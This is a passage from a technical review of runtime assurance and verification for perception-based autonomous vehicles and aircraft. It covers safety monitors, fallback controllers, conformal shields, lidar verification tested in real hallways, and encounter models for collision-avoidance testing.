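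## The view that safety needs checks and a fallback during operation

The error bounds, sensor models and failure rates described so far all rest on work done before the machine goes into service. None of them covers a smear on the lens or a kind of glare that nobody photographed. Some engineers therefore refuse to rely on any bound fixed in advance. They monitor perception while the machine runs and, if the assumptions about it fail, switch to a simpler action that they have proved safe.

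The case for checks and a fallback during operation is strongest for neural networks. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that nothing in a network's code can be traced to a design requirement, and that neither the usual structural tests for aviation software nor formal methods can yet make up for this. It proposes accepting that the network may behave unexpectedly and building the rest of the system so that this behavior cannot affect safety.

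Even one estimate outside a perception contract ends the guarantee, but if a monitor catches that estimate in time, the fallback can keep the machine safe. The safety argument also doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

### The architecture and the condition for its proof

The arrangement, known as *runtime assurance*, has four parts:

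- The main controller does the job well but has no safety proof.
- The monitor checks whether the machine can safely continue.
- The switch decides whose command reaches the motors or control surfaces.
- The fallback is a simple, verified action, such as full braking.

*Simplex*, a well-known version from the 1990s, switches completely from one controller to the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also describes a milder step, in which a filter changes one unsafe command and the main controller keeps running the system.

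*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. This is good evidence for the switch and the fallback, but weaker evidence for monitoring perception, because the ground doesn't move and can be mapped in advance.

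For the proof, let $C$ be the set of states that break no safety rule at this moment, and let $\phi(t; x)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of the fallback, starting from $x$. The fallback works from the states in

$$R = \{x : \phi(t; x) \in C \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi(T; x) \in C_b\}$$

where $C_b$ is a *backup set*, a part of $C$ that the machine never leaves under the fallback. For a car, $C_b$ can be all states in which it is standing still in a safe place.

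The switch accepts the main controller's command only if the machine will still be in $R$ at the next check. Otherwise it starts the fallback, which keeps the machine in $R$ by definition. The proof therefore requires the switch to start the fallback in time for it to work, whatever the main controller commands.

The braking rule in the first section has this form. A vehicle at 20 m/s that is 39 m from an obstacle hasn't hit anything, so it is in $C$. But it needs 40 m to stop, so it is outside $R$, and switching to the fallback can't prevent a collision.

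Engineers can compute $R$ in advance or simulate the fallback at every check. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the first option becomes intractable for complex systems with many state variables, while the second becomes less accurate the longer the fallback takes.

In their basic definition, the monitor and switch receive the true state, so the safety proof still lacks the premise about perception, here for the monitor's input.

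### States that could have produced an observation

A monitor can't check a perception contract $M(x)$ directly, because the true state $x$ isn't available during operation. Miao and colleagues instead use the contract's *preimage*, the set of all states that could have produced the observation:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

If perception satisfies the contract, this set always contains the true state. In the braking example with errors of up to 3 m, a reading of 44 m could mean a true distance anywhere from 41 to 47 m. The vehicle would have to brake if the true distance were 41 m, so it brakes, which agrees with the 45 m threshold found earlier. A learned preimage can be narrow for some observations and wide for others, so the vehicle doesn't need the same margin everywhere.

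Miao and colleagues keep using the ordinary controller instead of switching to a separate fallback. Their method picks the riskiest state that lies in both the preimage and $R$, and gives the controller the observation it would receive in that state with perfect perception. They prove that the machine stays in $R$ if the preimage always contains the true state and any command that keeps a riskier state in $R$ also keeps a less risky one there.

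The second condition is natural for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 41 m is also hard enough at 47 m. It is less natural for steering. In one example, Miao and colleagues measure risk by the distance from the lane centre, so a car 1 m to the left and a car 1 m to the right have equal risk but may need opposite steering. If the preimage contains both positions, steering for one could take the car out of its lane when it is in the other. They chose the weights in their actual risk function by trial to meet the condition.

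### The cruise-control tests

They tested the method in the 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios from the first section, 45 of which had ended in a collision or outside the lane. They learned the preimage from data instead of inverting a contract. A safe controller drove for three hours on three lane shapes in 20 weather settings, which produced about 5,000 pairs of observations and true states.

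They trained a *Bayesian neural network* on 80% of these pairs. Its weights are random variables, so repeated runs on the same observation return different states, which together serve as the preimage.

With the correction, 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) ended safely, and the nine that had been safe before stayed safe. The results depended strongly on the steering method:

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Safe with correction |
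|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic control | 15 | 15 |

In the logs of the 12 failures, the true state was sometimes outside the learned preimage, so the theorem did not apply. Miao and colleagues expect the same problem with any preimage learned from data.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. On test data, the preimage contained the true state for 91.2% of observations. At that rate, a drive with a few hundred observations would include dozens of misses, so many of the 33 recovered drives probably had some too. Their safety would then depend partly on how well the controller tolerated the misses, which may be why the three steering methods did so differently in the same weather. (The comparison isn't exact, because cars that steer differently also see different images.)

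Drives with the correction took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception, with a range of 1.0% to 5.2%, so the correction didn't achieve safety just by stopping the car. The increase was about as large in clear weather as in fog.

### A shield for uncertain estimates

A *shield* restricts the actions an agent may choose. Scarbro and colleagues first build one for an agent with perfect perception. It allows an action if the best possible strategy afterwards has at most a probability $\lambda$ of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They prove that the probability of becoming unsafe within $n$ steps is then at most

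$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$$

provided that the agent starts safely and never reaches a state where the shield allows no action. This bound can be very loose. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest value in their tests, it reaches 96% after 30 steps. Guaranteeing at most 1% over 30 steps would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0003.

For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues propose a *conformal shield*. It uses conformal prediction to get a set of states from the image, and allows only actions that the original shield allows in every one of those states. If one state requires a left turn and another a right turn, the conformal shield allows neither, whereas the method of Miao and colleagues would pick one of the two states. But the proved bound covers only perfect perception, and Scarbro and colleagues leave the imperfect case to future work.

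Their tests used images from a simulated TurtleBot following the centre line of a taxiway. The state had five possible positions and three headings, and an action sometimes had a different effect from the one intended, as it might in wind. For runs of up to 30 steps, PRISM calculated how likely the robot was to fail, to get stuck because no action was allowed, and to complete the run.

Raising the required probability that the set contains the true state from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer but left the robot stuck more often, because fewer actions are allowed in every state of a larger set. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that trusted a single estimate, but at the higher settings it often completed fewer. Scarbro and colleagues ended a run when the robot got stuck and did not model the fallback a real robot would then need, such as stopping or calling an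 operator.

The conformal shield avoids a problem with monitors that check proposed actions one by one. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, with independent errors, and the main controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one is accepted. The monitor then accepts one of the first ten with probability 40%, and one of the first 50 with probability 92%. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a guarantee for every possible main controller requires all permitted actions to be safe at once. If the predicted states include the true one, every action the conformal shield allows meets the original shield's limit, so repeated proposals don't make it more likely to allow an unsafe action.

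### Other signs of trouble

A monitor can also check whether the system is still in its operational design domain. Developers can describe this domain in Scenic, a programming language for driving and flying scenarios. Some variables in such a description, like the exact positions of other vehicles, can't be measured during operation. Mitra and colleagues report that Torfah and colleagues train a monitor to predict from the measurable variables alone whether the system is in its domain or about to leave it. Researchers have demonstrated this approach for driving, taxiing and landing.

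In the landing study described earlier, perception failed at certain sun angles. A monitor could calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's location, without using the camera. But the monitor can check only the conditions its developers thought to include, so it might miss others, such as a dirty lens.

Detectors of unfamiliar input don't need such a list. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a detector for automated vehicles that looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a perception method that doesn't use machine learning. However, familiar input doesn't guarantee accurate perception. TaxiNet gave the wrong heading for almost half of the test images in which the aircraft was headed right, and nothing suggests that those images were unusual.

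Other monitors examine the network itself. According to Mitra and colleagues, one of the taxiing studies analysed TaxiNet's behaviour near particular inputs and used the results to filter out images on which the network is likely to misbehave. This made the system safer in the analysis, but a filter based on typical behaviour can still let a wrong estimate through.

Păsăreanu and colleagues generated assumptions for TaxiNet, and the version that refers only to estimates can also serve as a monitor. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the monitor accepts the estimate "left of the line, pointing right" however many times in a row the network returns it. The estimate is wrong, but the controller responds by going straight, which is correct. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never becomes unsafe with this monitor. The result depends on a known starting state and on the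 model of how each command moves the aircraft. A gust that the model doesn't include could push the aircraft off course without triggering an alarm.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

If fog hides a vehicle from a car's camera, a monitor that uses the same image can't detect it either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a shared sensor, model or timing fault can undermine both the decision to allow a command and the fallback.

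Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every monitor. In the fog example, let $\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor lets the car drive on when a vehicle is hidden ahead, and $\beta$ the probability that it stops the car when the road is empty. Let $\delta$ measure how different the monitor's observations are in the two situations, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. Then

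$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ \ge\ 1$$

This is because the probability of driving on can differ between the two situations by at most $\delta$. If $\delta = 0.2$ and the monitor lets the car continue on an empty road 95% of the time, it also lets the car continue towards the hidden vehicle at least 75% of the time. If the fog hides the vehicle completely, $\delta$ is zero and looking for longer doesn't help.

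The system can still avoid harm if it chooses an action that is safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. Designers can also rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by keeping other vehicles off the road. Or they can increase $\delta$ by adding a sensor that reacts differently to the two situations, such as a radar that works in fog.

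Comparing sensors only helps if they fail for different reasons. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults that occur in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. For example, if a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If heavy rain affects both, so that the radar misses half of the obstacles the camera misses, the rate rises to once in 200. ACAS Xa relies on the same principle when it checks ADS-B positions by interrogation.

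Deliberate interference is harder to handle than ordinary faults. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies radio networks, points out that the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor assumes random errors with known statistics. An attacker can choose the errors, so it isn't clear that the monitor can evaluate the switching condition.

### Late alarms and false alarms

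A monitor may need several images to tell a fault from a brief flicker. Meanwhile, the vehicle keeps moving, possibly under a wrong command. The proof holds only if the vehicle is still in $R$ when the alarm comes, so engineers need to limit the delay and account for the distance the vehicle covers during it.

In the braking example, suppose the main controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². With a check every 0.1 seconds, the formula by Mitsch and colleagues gives a safe distance of about 43 m. If the monitor needs another half second to confirm a fault, the distance rises to about 60 m. The vehicle has to keep this distance even while perception works, because a fault could begin at any moment. It is hard to see how anyone could prove a limit on the confirmation time for a detector of unfamiliar input, since the detector may never raise an alarm.

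Making the monitor more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The estimates-only TaxiNet monitor raises an alarm whenever the network violates its assumption, which is almost certain to happen on a long enough run. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that developers use the violation probability to judge how often the system would abort.

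False alarms matter more if the fallback is risky, such as emergency braking with another car close behind. Returning control as soon as the alarm ends can make the system alternate rapidly between controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* systems, which stay with the fallback until a set release condition is met. These avoid the alternation, but each false alarm interrupts the task for longer.

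### Fallbacks for an aircraft in flight

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer reports a demonstration in which several different monitors helped keep an aircraft taxiing system safe despite defects in its neural network. An aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway, but a fixed-wing aircraft in flight does not have that fallback.

The proof requires a backup set that the aircraft can stay in, but the aircraft doesn't have to stop there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of *loiter circles*, which a fixed-wing aircraft can fly repeatedly in a place known to be clear of obstacles. Fuel limits how long it can do so, and another aircraft can fly into a circle that is clear of terrain.

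If a monitor detects that the camera has failed, the fallback must either be safe wherever the intruder might be or locate it with another sensor. If the intruder could be just above or just below, neither climbing nor descending is safe in both cases. A transponder-based system could locate intruders that carry transponders, and *GURU* lists a verified detect-and-avoid algorithm as a possible fallback for learned components. But the camera is needed for traffic without transponders, such as some gliders, which a transponder-based fallback can't locate.

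The fallback also has to start early. In the head-on example for the vertical safe regions, an ownship that first moved the wrong way for three seconds needed about 28,500 ft to get clear. The aircraft would have to detect the intruder and complete any switch before the intruder comes that close. If the camera detects it later, the climb may no longer be safe, even if the monitor and switch work perfectly.

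Flight-test plans have kept a person as the last resort. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a hypothetical test in which a neural network steers an aircraft back into formation behind another. Runtime assurance provides collision avoidance and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The plan allows only daytime flights with two aircraft and includes separate tests of the collision avoidance, with a scripted controller in place of the network. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests for autonomous aircraft in urban areas, where the assurance software runs independently of the autopilot and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

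## Whether error bounds found on models and test data hold on real sensors

Each approach described so far relies on an unproven claim about the real sensor. Researchers can check such claims on models and recorded data, but they disagree about how far the results apply to a sensor in a new building, in different weather or in front of an untested object.

### The gap between model and world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

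In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concludes that a proof of the warning system's software would not have prevented the false alarm. In the notation used here, the moon is part of the environment $e$, but the designers had left it out of the range $E'$, so the alarm would have occurred even with a correct proof for every $e$ in $E'$.

Smith separates the relation between a program and a model from the relation between that model and the world. A proof of correctness covers only the first. It shows that a program and its specification, both written in terms of the model, agree with each other, which Smith would prefer to call "relative consistency". Smith argues that there is no theory of the relation between the model and the world. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal. A bicycle contains too little metal to trigger them, so the cyclist keeps waiting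 even though the program is working as specified.

A simulation has the same limitation, because the simulator is itself a model. Much of the evidence in earlier sections comes from simulated cameras, including the tests of the cruise controllers, the farm robot, the landing aircraft and the drone that flew through gates. A failure in such a test is stronger evidence than a pass. A lane detector that fails in simulated glare will probably have trouble with real glare, but one that passes has been tested only on the kinds of glare the simulator can draw.

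Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, makes the stricter claim that no method can guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory. Fetzer reasons that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and what we know about causes comes from experience. This argument also applies to cameras if it is right about processors.

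In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) applies the argument to recent proposals for proving AI systems safe. One example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that faults inside the software would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

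Dickson also points out that a proof about the physical world needs accurate data on its initial state, and that getting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. For a controller, this is the perception problem, and it recurs at every step. Dickson expects that guarantees will, at best, cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

### Guarantees relative to a stated model

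Critics of Fetzer answered that the gap between a machine and its mathematical description can be very small. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise's 1989 review of the controversy, reports an example from Bevier and two colleagues. A physical AND gate, one of the basic switches in a processor, doesn't always behave like the logical AND function, but the difference is so small that it hardly matters.

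This is a good answer for processors, because manufacturers design each gate to behave like the function. It is much weaker for cameras, because their images also depend on conditions that no one controls, such as rain, low sun and wet tarmac, and these may not match the camera model.

Barwise warns against confusing a model with the thing it describes, and accepts that one can rarely prove that they match. But he says the same is true of all applied mathematics, and that people have good reason to trust a model that has predicted the facts well. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly describes theorems about the real world as theorems about models, whose predictions we check.

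*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes safety guarantees that depend on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. Developers would supply this model and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then show that the system meets the specification in that model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

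Under this proposal, the world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, allow for more than can happen. Such a model can be useful without being accurate. For a laser scanner, it might allow every reading to be wrong by up to 10 cm and any three readings to be missing. A safety proof for this model would apply in every building where the scanner stays within those limits, whatever causes its errors. As with a perception contract, a model that allows more error fits more buildings but makes the proof harder.

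Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests alone, because the conditions of use may change. For instance, a self-driving car's safe record may become a poor guide if other drivers start to behave more aggressively. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own proposal. The figures of 10 cm and three missing readings would have to come from tests, and renovating the building could make them wrong. An explicit model adds a limit that engineers can check while the machine is in use, so they can discover that four readings were missing even if the machine didn't crash.

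Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Dickson makes a different but compatible point about structural engineering, treating it as a source of good estimates and objecting when researchers promise failure rates of zero.

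A commenter on Dickson's essay finds its criticism of the most ambitious claims fairly reasonable, but objects that it treats the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same as those claims. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, likewise describe provable safety as one strategy within the broader family of guaranteed safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favours using it alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

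Recent progress has mostly been in proving that programs meet their specifications. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. He also reports that neural networks that write code together with a proof of its correctness succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and in 27% of cases in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. If these tools keep improving, proofs about controllers will take less work, but engineers will still have to measure how the sensor behaves.

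### A racing car with a verified network

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural networks for a small racing car and then used them to drive the real car. Few studies compare a proof with a real sensor this directly.

The car drives along a hallway with right-angled turns, at up to about 2.4 m/s. Its only sensor is a *lidar*, which sends out laser rays in a fan and measures how far each travels before it hits something. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. Ten times per second, a neural network receives distances from the scan and sets the steering angle. No other component estimates the car's position, so the controller acts directly on sensor data.

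The hallway makes it possible to write the perception map as a formula. If a wall is at distance $d$ and a ray leaves the car at an angle $\varphi$ from the shortest line to that wall, the reading is

$$y = \frac{d}{\cos \varphi}$$

Near a turn, a ray may hit any of four walls. The model determines which one by comparing the ray's angle with the angles to the two corners. If the ray hits nothing within 5 m, the model returns 5 m, because this lidar's readings were unreliable beyond that distance.

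Some rays' readings are very sensitive to the car's heading. If a ray points straight at a wall 0.75 m away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about a tenth of a millimetre. If the ray is 80 degrees from the shortest line to the wall, the same turn can lengthen the reading from 4.32 to 4.79 m. If the heading is known only to within a degree, the verifier has to allow for this range. It also has to check separate cases when a ray might hit either of two walls, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

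Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every step without a crash and a penalty for sharp steering. The penalty was meant to produce smooth steering, which is easier to verify. They trained six networks with DDPG and six with TD3, a later version of DDPG that makes training more stable. Each network took 21 rays as input and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

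They wanted to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the first seven seconds, which takes it around a turn and about halfway down the next hallway. They divided the 20 cm range of possible starting positions into 0.5 cm pieces and used Verisig to compute every position the car could reach from each piece. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

Verisig succeeded for 10 of the 12 networks. Checking a single piece took between 1 and 6.5 hours on average, so a whole network needed from about two days to nearly three weeks of processor time. Only about a tenth of this time went to the network, and the rest went to computing the car's motion and the geometry of the rays.

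With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces for a network with 64 neurons per layer. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours. Verisig did not finish for a larger network with 41 rays, or for either network with 61 rays. The limit was therefore around 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan.

### The same networks in a real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a ray bounces off such a surface, the lidar often gets no usable echo, so it reads as if there were no wall in that direction.

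Ivanov and colleagues first measured how well the model fitted the other rays. With the car standing still at a known position, more than 90% of the readings were within 5 cm of the prediction. They think the larger errors came mostly from measuring the car's heading inaccurately.

They then drove each of the 12 networks ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. Altogether, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the surfaces covered, and 72 of 120 without the covers. Grouping the networks by how the verification went gives these totals:

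| Verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Succeeded only with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Did not succeed | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The ten verified networks would never have crashed if the model had been exact, but they crashed in ten of 100 runs even with the surfaces covered. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to lidar faults that the covers did not eliminate.

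They conclude that the model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects the rays, and that verification then correlates strongly with safe driving. The measurements support the first conclusion. The table supports the second less clearly, because the two unverified networks drove just as safely as the others when the surfaces were covered. A failed verification doesn't show that a network is unsafe, but we can't tell from these runs whether the verified networks were better.

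In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one unverified network was safe in eight. The seven networks that passed with the larger pieces did better as a group. Ivanov and colleagues had expected something like this, because a network that needs smaller pieces tends to react more strongly to small changes in its input. However, six of the seven were trained with TD3, and the seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in only two runs. Overall, the TD3 networks were safe in 50 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60. The advantage may therefore come from the training algorithm and not from whatever made the networks easy to verify.

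### Adding the fault to the model

After the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues found that the scans were missing groups of rays near the turn. They simulated a similar fault by removing five rays at random in that area. All four networks they show had passed verification.

| Network | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 24% | 0 of 10 |
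| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The improved simulation separates the weak networks from the strong ones quite well, which is good evidence that engineers can repair a model once they know what is missing. It doesn't show that they could have known what was missing beforehand, because they copied the fault from scans that had already led to crashes. Testing the unchanged fault model in another building would show whether it can predict crashes.

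Ivanov and colleagues knew about the missing rays but could not train a network that coped with them using the algorithms they had. They had already varied the starting position and added noise to the measurements, as is usually advised for training in simulation. They suggest networks that take earlier scans into account, which might recognise that a wall cannot disappear between scans.

### Noise models learned from data

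A later study listed by Mitra and colleagues keeps the ideal formula and learns from data how far real readings depart from it. It covers the same type of racing car and Mountain Car, a standard control problem. The study combines a *canonical* (idealised) model of the environment with noise models derived from data, and again uses Verisig. Mitra and colleagues classify its guarantee as non-probabilistic, so the result is a worst-case statement about the model with its learned noise.

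Including a noise limit in the proof makes it more realistic for readings that are a few centimetres off, with moderate drawbacks. A limit based on the hallway measurements would still have to be chosen carefully. If each of 21 readings had an independent 10% chance of being more than 5 cm off, only about 11% of scans would have all 21 readings within 5 cm. Errors in the measured heading affect many rays at once, so the true share could be quite different, and engineers would have to measure it for whole scans.

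Missing rays are much harder to include. If a wall is 1 m away and the ray gets no echo, the reading is 5 m, an error of 4 m. A noise limit wide enough to cover that would allow almost any reading almost anywhere, and no controller could be safe under it. The model instead has to treat each ray as either present, with a small error, or missing. If up to five of 21 rays may be missing, there are 27,896 possible combinations in each scan, and a seven-second run has 70 scans. The verifier has to account for all of these combinations, though it doesn't have to try them one by one.

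The limit of five missing lidar rays needs to be justified, because the number that go missing depends on the glass, metal and polished floors in the building. Lidar has no such physical limit, and most of the rays could disappear in a corridor of mirrors.

Other methods still have few results from real sensors. The three office runs with the TurtleBot are encouraging, but Leeman and colleagues had fitted the error bound for that environment.

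### Cameras that look for other aircraft

For aircraft collision avoidance, the most important real sensors to test are those that detect aircraft without transponders, such as some gliders. None of the ACAS X and ACAS Xu proofs described earlier includes a measurement of how often a camera misses aircraft. A calculation with assumed numbers shows why that rate would depend heavily on conditions.

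Suppose an unmanned aircraft flying at 60 m/s meets a glider head-on at 40 m/s. In the earlier climb example, the ownship needed about 6 seconds to gain 100 ft if it reacted at once, and about 17 seconds if it first moved the wrong way. Adding three seconds for the tracker to settle gives 9 to 20 seconds. The two aircraft close at 100 m/s, so the camera has to detect the glider from at least 0.9 to 2 km away.

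If the camera covers 60 degrees with 2,000 pixels, each pixel covers a width of about 1.05 m at 2 km. Seen from the front, a glider's fuselage fills perhaps 40% of one pixel, and the wings are so thin that they add little. How much the pixel changes depends on the background. If the glider is 50% brighter than the forest behind it, the pixel gets 20% brighter. If the glider differs from a white cloud by 5%, the pixel changes by 2%, which ordinary image noise can easily hide.

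Movement makes this worse. If the camera turns at 30 degrees per second and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the image smears over ten pixels, and the 2% change becomes about 0.2% in each pixel.

The software could respond to fainter spots, but this causes false alarms. An image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels has three million places where an aircraft might appear. At ten images per second, a test that goes wrong once in a billion times at each place produces a false detection about every half minute. Requiring the spot to appear in several consecutive images removes most random false detections but delays the warning. It doesn't remove birds or bright cloud edges, which persist from image to image.

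A single detection range for such a camera would therefore mean little. A useful requirement would specify the share of aircraft the camera must detect at a given distance, for each kind of background and light, and set a limit on false alarms. Engineers would then have to test the camera in flight with real aircraft, because an image generator or simulator can leave out the haze and cloud edges that cause detection errors.

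### Errors that stay within a bound and errors that do not

If an altimeter rounds to the nearest 100 ft, rounding adds an error of at most 50 ft in any weather, though the measurement may already be wrong before it is rounded. Timing errors in a transponder reply are similarly bounded as long as the equipment works.

Random noise has no strict limit, but large errors can be rare. If a lidar's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, fewer than one reading in a million is off by more than 10 cm. Engineers can treat 10 cm as a bound and account separately for the small chance of a larger error. But they need to check that the rare large errors follow the same distribution as the common small ones, and a short test cannot show this.

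The effect of blur depends on an object's size and distance. For a large, nearby object such as a runway, engineers can use the camera's motion and exposure time to calculate how far blur might shift an edge. For a distant glider, the same blur can spread the signal so thinly that the detector misses the glider entirely, so the error is no longer a bounded shift.

When a sensor misses an object or picks up a reflection, it measures the wrong quantity rather than the right one with a small error, so a larger safety margin doesn't help, as in the braking example. Engineers can try to limit how often this happens and for how long, or how many rays it affects at once.

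An error bound learned from data may not hold in unfamiliar scenes. Mitra and colleagues stress that the images used to estimate error rates must accurately represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

An error that occurs by chance once in a million scans may occur in every scan if somebody causes it deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about testing in general, noting that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A worst-case proof still holds under attack if the errors stay within its bound, but somebody who can shine a laser into the lens or broadcast false positions may cause errors larger than a bound measured in ordinary operation.

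### Evidence that would change minds

No experiment could refute Fetzer's argument against claims of complete reliability, because the next case could still fail after any number of successful tests. But an engineer who claims only that a bound will probably hold in certain conditions is making an empirical claim, which tests can support or undermine.

Smith and Dickson are more open to evidence. Smith notes that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time in the situations it was built for, and regards a proof as added insurance at best. Smith even counts the paths of aircraft approaching an airport among the more regular and predictable things to model. Dickson is sceptical partly because examples are absent, and argues that if strong guarantees about physical systems were practical, several would already exist because they would be worth a lot of money.

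For a convincing example, the developers would need to fix the sensor model and error limits before the test. Other people would choose the buildings, weather or traffic, and would count every observation outside the limits, including those that did no harm. For the racing car, these testers could check the fault model with five missing rays in 20 new hallways. If almost all scans stayed within the model and the car stopped crashing under the verified networks, sceptics would have good reason to trust the proof in hallways of that kind.

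The case for error bounds weakens if each new hallway reveals another kind of fault, or if a model broad enough to include the known faults makes every proof fail, as happened with the worst-case analysis of TaxiNet. Supporters of bounds would then have to narrow the permitted operating conditions, add a different sensor or settle for a probabilistic guarantee.

Engineers can also change the surroundings to suit the model. Covering the reflective surfaces reduced the crashes from 48 to 11 in 120 runs without any change to the networks. A warehouse owner could do the same and inspect the covers regularly. The nearest equivalent in aviation is to require every aircraft in an airspace to carry a working transponder, so that avoidance systems there no longer depend on a camera to spot a glider against a cloud.

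## Whether tests can show failure rates low enough for aviation

Aviation authorities accepted TCAS and ACAS Xa mainly on the evidence of simulated encounters and flight tests, which include sensor errors and pilots who ignore advice. They did not require a proof that the systems always work, so anyone who prefers a probability of safety to a worst-case guarantee can cite this as a precedent. This kind of evidence works well for showing a large cut in collision risk, which was the requirement for these systems, but it is much less suited to showing that something fails at most once in a billion flight hours, as regulators require of the most critical functions on an airliner.

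### Encounters drawn from radar data

Aircraft rarely come close enough to collide, so recordings of real traffic contain too few dangerous cases for a test. Engineers fit an *encounter model* to the recordings, which is a probability distribution over the last minute or so before two aircraft pass each other, and they can sample millions of artificial encounters from it. The model covers only encounters in which airspace rules and air traffic control have already failed to keep the aircraft apart.

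In *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe how they built such encounter models for the United States. If an air traffic controller is handling at least one of the aircraft, its pilot has probably been warned about the other, so the two flight paths are related and the model has to sample them jointly. If two light aircraft meet by chance, the model can sample each path separately. The transponder code distinguishes the two cases, because aircraft flying visually without a controller's help usually transmit 1200.

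At each time step, the model draws a new vertical rate, turn rate and acceleration for each aircraft, with probabilities that depend on the current values, the altitude and the class of airspace. A full table of these probabilities would have hundreds of millions of entries, far more than the data could fill. Kochenderfer and colleagues used a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which records only the direct dependencies between variables and so needs only thousands of numbers. Their simulated aircraft can manoeuvre several times, as real ones often do. Earlier models allowed only one turn and one change of vertical speed, which made the task too easy for trackers that lag behind sudden manoeuvres.

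The data are poorest for aircraft without transponders, which other aircraft can detect only by camera or radar. Ground radar measures their horizontal position but not their altitude, and clutter hides many of their tracks. Tracks of aircraft using transponder code 1200 are a reasonable substitute for much of this traffic, but not for balloons, ultralights and gliders, which fly differently. Researchers have since built separate models for these.

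### How much TCAS reduces the risk

The standard measure is the *risk ratio*:

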